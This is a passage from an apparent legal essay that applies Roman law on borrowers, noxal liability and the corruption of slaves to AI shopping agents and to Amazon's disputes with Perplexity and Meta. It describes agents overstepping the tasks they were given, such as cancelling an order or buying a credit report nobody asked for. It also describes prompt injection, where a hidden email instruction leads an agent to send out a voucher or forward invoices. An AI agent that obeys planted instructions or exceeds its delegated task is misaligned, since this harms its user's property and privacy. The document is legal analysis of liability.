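An Amazon customer is herself a kind of borrower, since she uses Amazon's computers on Amazon's terms. Gaius held that a borrower who lends the thing to someone else commits theft (Digest 47.2.55.1). The customer has therefore wronged Amazon if letting the Assistant into her account counts as lending the computers to it, and if she knew that Amazon objected.

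Perplexity would then be a second borrower, in a worse position than the first. It had Amazon's refusal in writing, it did not identify the Assistant to Amazon, and it gains from a product that people want to use. The man who borrowed silver for a dinner and took it to the country also concealed something the owner would have wanted to know. The jurists expected the person who knew the owner would object to be the same person who gained, and Perplexity fits both descriptions. But the Ninth Circuit held that the customer did the accessing.

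If the Assistant is only a tool, however, the customer has not lent her access to anyone else. She is like a borrower who rides the horse herself but uses a bridle the owner dislikes. The remaining question is whether the terms of the loan allow that bridle. Smith's ruling leads to much the same question, because he added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through the terms it sets for its customers.

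Roman law let an owner sue the person he had dealt with, even if someone further along had caused the loss. When the cleaner lent a customer's garment to Titius and a thief stole it from Titius, the customer could sue the cleaner, and the cleaner could sue the thief. Under the same rule, Amazon would sue its customers, who could then sue Perplexity. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, but Wu finds no evidence in the record that it closed any over the Assistant. A shop has little reason to act against its own customers, and a claim over one customer's shopping trip would be unlikely to cover a lawyer's fees.

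Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported in September that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated terms they had agreed to. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse could use people's passwords without seeing them.

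A customer who has read that popup can't honestly believe that Amazon consents, but she may still think she is entitled to use her account with whatever software she likes. The older Roman law excused a man who took something by force in the mistaken belief that it was his own, so her sincere belief might have cleared her of theft. Perplexity could raise the same defense, since it has argued all along that the choice belongs to the customer.

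### Whose errand was it?

Wu proposes that a court ask whose errand the agent was running, regardless of which machine sent the request. The court would start by presuming that an agent working on its user's task shares the user's right to access the platform. The platform could overturn this presumption by showing that a particular visit served the ends of the agent's provider. An agent that looks up kettles for a customer who wants one is running her errand, but the provider is running its own if it uses her login to copy the prices of ten thousand other products into its database.

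This idea has a long history in employment law. In a leading case, *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a man in London, and the cart's owner answered that his servants had no business driving there. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable for a servant who makes a detour on the master's business, but not for one who has gone off on "a frolic of his own". The courts of Brutus's time, by contrast, convicted borrowers for a detour.

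The difficulty is that the platform cannot see whose purpose a request serves. A request for an Amazon product page looks the same whether a customer wants a kettle or a provider wants a price. Wu answers that the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers, and that a lawsuit would reveal the rest because each side has to disclose relevant evidence. Amazon's engineers identified Comet by a digital fingerprint in its traffic.

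However, a fingerprint shows only which software is visiting, not why. Ten thousand look-ups in an hour would expose a provider, but a single look-up that serves the customer first and the provider's database afterwards would not. Disclosure in a lawsuit helps only a platform that has already decided to sue. The provider normally has both the instruction and the record of what the agent did, so it seems fairer to make the provider produce them once a platform has pointed to suspicious traffic. Wu puts the burden on the platform mainly because the act is a criminal law and people need fair notice of what it forbids. That reason is much weaker in a dispute over contract terms.

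Wu's test also allows for only two kinds of errand, the user's and the provider's. Suppose an agent sent to buy a kettle cancels an order that the customer placed last week, which helps neither her nor the provider. Under Wu's rule, the visit still counts as hers, because nobody can connect it to an aim of the provider's. This is the right response to Amazon, which would have let her cancel the order herself, but it doesn't address the customer's own objection that she agreed only to the purchase of a kettle.

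Agency law does give the customer grounds for complaint. Wu quotes Orin Kerr, whose work on gates the Supreme Court cited in *Van Buren*, for the view that someone acting for an account holder has narrower rights than the account holder, covering only the delegated task and what it requires. Wu adds that software cannot hold authority, so the provider behind the software is the party that can exceed it. The customer's complaint about the cancelled order would then be against the provider, although nobody at the company knew about the order.

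### The slave who could not be sued

In Rome, the assistant or employee in Perplexity's post would often have been a slave. A slave bought, sold and carried messages for his master, but he legally owned nothing, and nobody could sue him, just as nobody can sue an AI agent.

A victim of a slave's theft sued the master, who could either pay the penalty or hand over the slave. Lawyers call this noxal liability, from *noxa*, which Justinian's *Institutes* explain as the body that did the wrong (4.8.1). The reason they give for the choice is that a slave's wickedness should not cost his master more than the slave himself. If the stolen thing was worth *v* and the slave was worth *s*, a master whose slave was not caught in the act could therefore limit his loss from the penalty to:

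min(2*v*, *s*)

Suppose the slave was worth 1,000 sesterces. If he stole a cup worth 400, the master would pay 800 and keep him. If he stole a dish worth 900, the master would owe 1,800 and would lose less by handing over the slave. The master also had to give up anything from the theft that had reached him (Digest 13.1.4). Roman law dealt separately with the slave's wrong and the master's gain, which the law on borrowers treats together.

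A master who was at fault lost the option of surrender. Ulpian holds that if a slave kills with his master's knowledge, the master is liable in full, as if he himself had killed (9.4.2 pr.). In noxal actions generally, a master counts as knowing if he could have forbidden the act and did not (9.4.3).

Under Baron Parke's rule, an English master was not liable for a servant's frolic, and the victim had to sue the servant. Noxal liability made a Roman master liable even when his slave had acted for the slave's own purposes, though never for more than the slave was worth unless the master shared the blame. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent can't be sued, so the victim would have no one to sue if a court decided that the agent had gone on a frolic.

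Handing over the wrongdoer makes little sense for software. A provider could surrender one copy of the model, keep selling the same service from another, and lose nothing. If it had to surrender its only copy of a leading model, it would lose something worth far more than most of the damage agents do, and the victim would get a system that few people can run safely. The limit on liability is easier to apply to software than the surrender. A provider or user could put up a fixed sum, or buy insurance for it, which is roughly the purpose of the "digital peculium" in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*.

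### Whose slave is the agent?

Noxal liability requires a master, who might be either the user or the provider. The user gives the orders, but the provider made the model and can usually withdraw it.

Paul writes that when a slave on loan commits a wrong, the victim sues the owner, not the borrower, especially if the owner can get the slave back (9.4.22 pr.). By that reasoning, a provider that runs an agent on its own servers is the master, since it can cut off access at any moment. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like a slave the provider has sold. In Roman law, noxal liability followed the slave to his new owner, so the person who runs the downloaded model would be responsible.

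But the edict of the aediles, the magistrates in charge of the markets, required a seller to tell buyers whether a slave was ill, had a habit of running away, or had committed a wrong for which a master might still have to pay (21.1.1.1). The lender of a slave had a similar duty. If the slave stole from the borrower, the borrower had a noxal action against the lender, and he could also sue on the loan if the lender had known that the slave was a thief and the borrower had not (13.6.22). AI companies now publish system cards that describe how their models overstep in testing. A Roman lender who gave such a warning would have escaped the claim on the loan, but a warning in a document of several hundred pages that the borrower never opened would hardly have counted.

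The choice of master matters most when the agent harms its own user. Under Justinian's *Institutes* 4.1.12, a slave who takes something from his master commits theft, but the master cannot sue for it, because no obligation can arise between a master and someone in his power.

| | The user is the master | The provider is the master and lends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes from its user** | No action for theft | User has a noxal action against the provider |
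| **Agent takes from someone else** | Victim sues the user | Victim sues the provider |

If Emily is the master, she has no remedy for her deleted emails, even though deleting them was the kind of wrong that made the borrower a useful model. She can only stop using the agent, much as a Roman master dealt with a thieving slave at home. If the provider is the master, she can sue the provider. In a case like Amazon's, the provider, not the customer, would also be liable to the platform, which is the opposite of the Ninth Circuit's answer. The two results do not strictly conflict, because Smith was interpreting one verb in a criminal statute and expressly left other kinds of liability open.

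### Planted instructions and the copied registers

Under the second half of the rule in the *Institutes*, a master could sue anyone who helped or advised his slave to steal from him for theft, because a theft had taken place even though the master could not sue the slave. An attacker who plants instructions in an email that get Emily's agent to send him a gift voucher from her account would be in the adviser's position.

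If the slave had carried nothing off, the master could use the action for corrupting a slave. The praetor's edict gave double damages against anyone who maliciously persuaded another's slave to do something that made the slave worse (11.3.1 pr.). Ulpian's examples include persuading or bribing a slave who manages his master's business to falsify the accounts. He applies the same action to anyone who persuades a slave to copy his master's registers (47.2.52.24).

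Suppose a stranger sends Emily a message with a hidden instruction for any AI agent that reads it to forward her last ten invoices, and her agent does so. The stranger has used only words, and Emily's own agent has made the copies. She still has the invoices and has lost only their secrecy. The case of the registers shares all these features and is the closest Roman parallel to an attack on an AI agent.

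The action also does not depend on what the agent knew. A judge would have to establish the stranger's malice, which the hidden line makes fairly obvious, but would not have to decide whether the model mistook the line for Emily's own instruction. Ulpian notes that someone who acts without malice, or as a joke, is not liable (11.3.3 pr.), so a shop that openly asks visiting agents to use a particular page would be safe.

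Justinian's ruling of 530 extends the action for corruption to failed attempts, as in the case of Titius and the slave who told his master. This would matter a great deal for agents, because most attempts to corrupt them fail, as they did in AuthorizationBench's runs with malicious instructions. The older law would have given the owner no such action over the failed attempts, while Justinian's would make each attacker liable. But the action awards double the loss, so it is hard to see how a judge today would set the sum when there is no loss.

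The parallel is weakest on what corruption means. A slave who had learned to steal might steal again, so the damages included the fall in his value as well as whatever he had taken. An agent may start its next session with no trace of the hidden line, in which case it is worth as much as before. The damage lasts if the line is in the notes or summaries that the agent keeps between sessions. The parallel is also weak in practice, because a Roman master could usually accuse a neighbour, while the author of a hidden line may be anonymous and abroad. Emily would then have to bear the loss or recover it from the provider.

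### Objections to the slave model

Andrew Katz and the writers who followed him were mainly interested in the *peculium*. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, used the comparison for a different purpose in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people should treat robots as property that serves them, so that owners and makers could not shift their responsibility to a machine. Her argument fits the Roman rule of noxal liability well, because a master could not defend himself by saying that the slave had done it.

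Many people object to the word "slave", and Bryson has expressed regret over it. A Roman slave was a human being. The law that limited his master's loss also let the master hand him over to the person he had wronged, and the sums in the formula above put a price on a person. Justinian's textbook describes slavery as contrary to nature (1.3.2). It also reports with approval that people had come to reject surrendering children in this way (4.8.7), yet it keeps the rule for slaves. Using this law as a neutral technical resource risks treating the people it harmed as unimportant.

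The philosopher David Gunkel raises another concern in *Robot Rights* (2018), arguing that a society of masters and mechanical slaves could do harm even if the machines felt nothing, because owning slaves has always affected the character of the owners. Others worry that some future AI systems may have interests of their own, and that the law would then have placed them in a category designed for beings whose interests did not count. Neither concern shows that noxal liability makes the wrong party pay for an agent's mistakes today, but both are reasons to look for another legal model that gives the same result.

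Roman law also required the owner of an animal that did damage to pay for the damage or surrender the animal. The *Institutes* explain that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it has no understanding (4.9 pr.). This rule makes the owner responsible without involving human slavery, and a judge need not decide what the animal knew. Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and law, recommends animals as the better comparison for robots in general in *The New Breed* (2021). For AI agents, the animal rule is rather too simple. It covers damage but not theft, so the owner of the borrowed horse would get nothing if the horse came back unharmed. It also doesn't address planted written instructions, which can mislead an AI agent but not an animal. The slave cases are useful because a slave could understand an order and exceed it, which is also what made enslaving him wrong.

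### What user and provider might owe

Current writing on agency law mostly reaches the Ninth Circuit's starting point through different reasoning. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that Wu quotes, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Wu also cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because an AI program has no intentions, courts should judge whoever uses it by an objective standard, asking what a reasonable user or provider would have done.

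These principles leave open how to divide responsibility between the user and the provider. Wu would divide it according to whose task the agent was carrying out. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how each provider helps its users, and to hold the provider responsible once it crosses a line that no court has yet drawn. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. He asks whether, under Smith's reasoning, Ticketmaster would have had to pursue the brokers instead. Goldman also warns that if users were liable, they would have to check whether each website permits their software before visiting it.

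Roman double damages would affect the two payers very differently. Suppose that in one task out of 1,000 an agent orders a $40 credit report that nobody asked for, at a third party's expense. The penalty is $80. A user who delegates 100 tasks a month can expect to owe it about once in ten months, or $8 a month on average. She cannot retrain the model, and she probably would not spend an hour a month narrowing the agent's credentials to save $8. The penalty would therefore fall on her mostly by chance and have little effect on how the agent behaves.

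A provider whose agents carry out a million tasks a month would face 1,000 such orders, costing third parties $40,000. Suppose it could prevent them all by spending $30,000 a month. Whether that is worth its while depends on how many victims notice and sue:

| Victims who notice and sue | Provider owes the value | Provider owes double |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Half | $20,000 | $40,000 |
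| One in ten | $4,000 | $8,000 |

Double damages make prevention worthwhile for the provider if half the victims sue, but not if only one in ten does. Single damages are too low in both cases. Doubling is therefore a sensible rule for providers when wrongs come to light about half the time, but it is too weak for the many small oversteps that users never notice. It also does almost nothing for a platform in Amazon's position, because the loss being doubled is the negligible cost of one more website visit. According to Constantin's account, Amazon's real grievance includes agents bypassing its personalised shopping pages, but a court would struggle to put a price on that for a single visit.

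The Roman doubling also punished dishonesty, and it is not clear that the provider has been dishonest. No employee knows about any particular credit report, but the company may know from its own tests, before any order goes out, that one task in 1,000 goes wrong in this way and that it could prevent this for $30,000 a month. Ulpian's master, who could have forbidden the act and did not, knew which slave was about to do what, whereas the provider knows only the rate.
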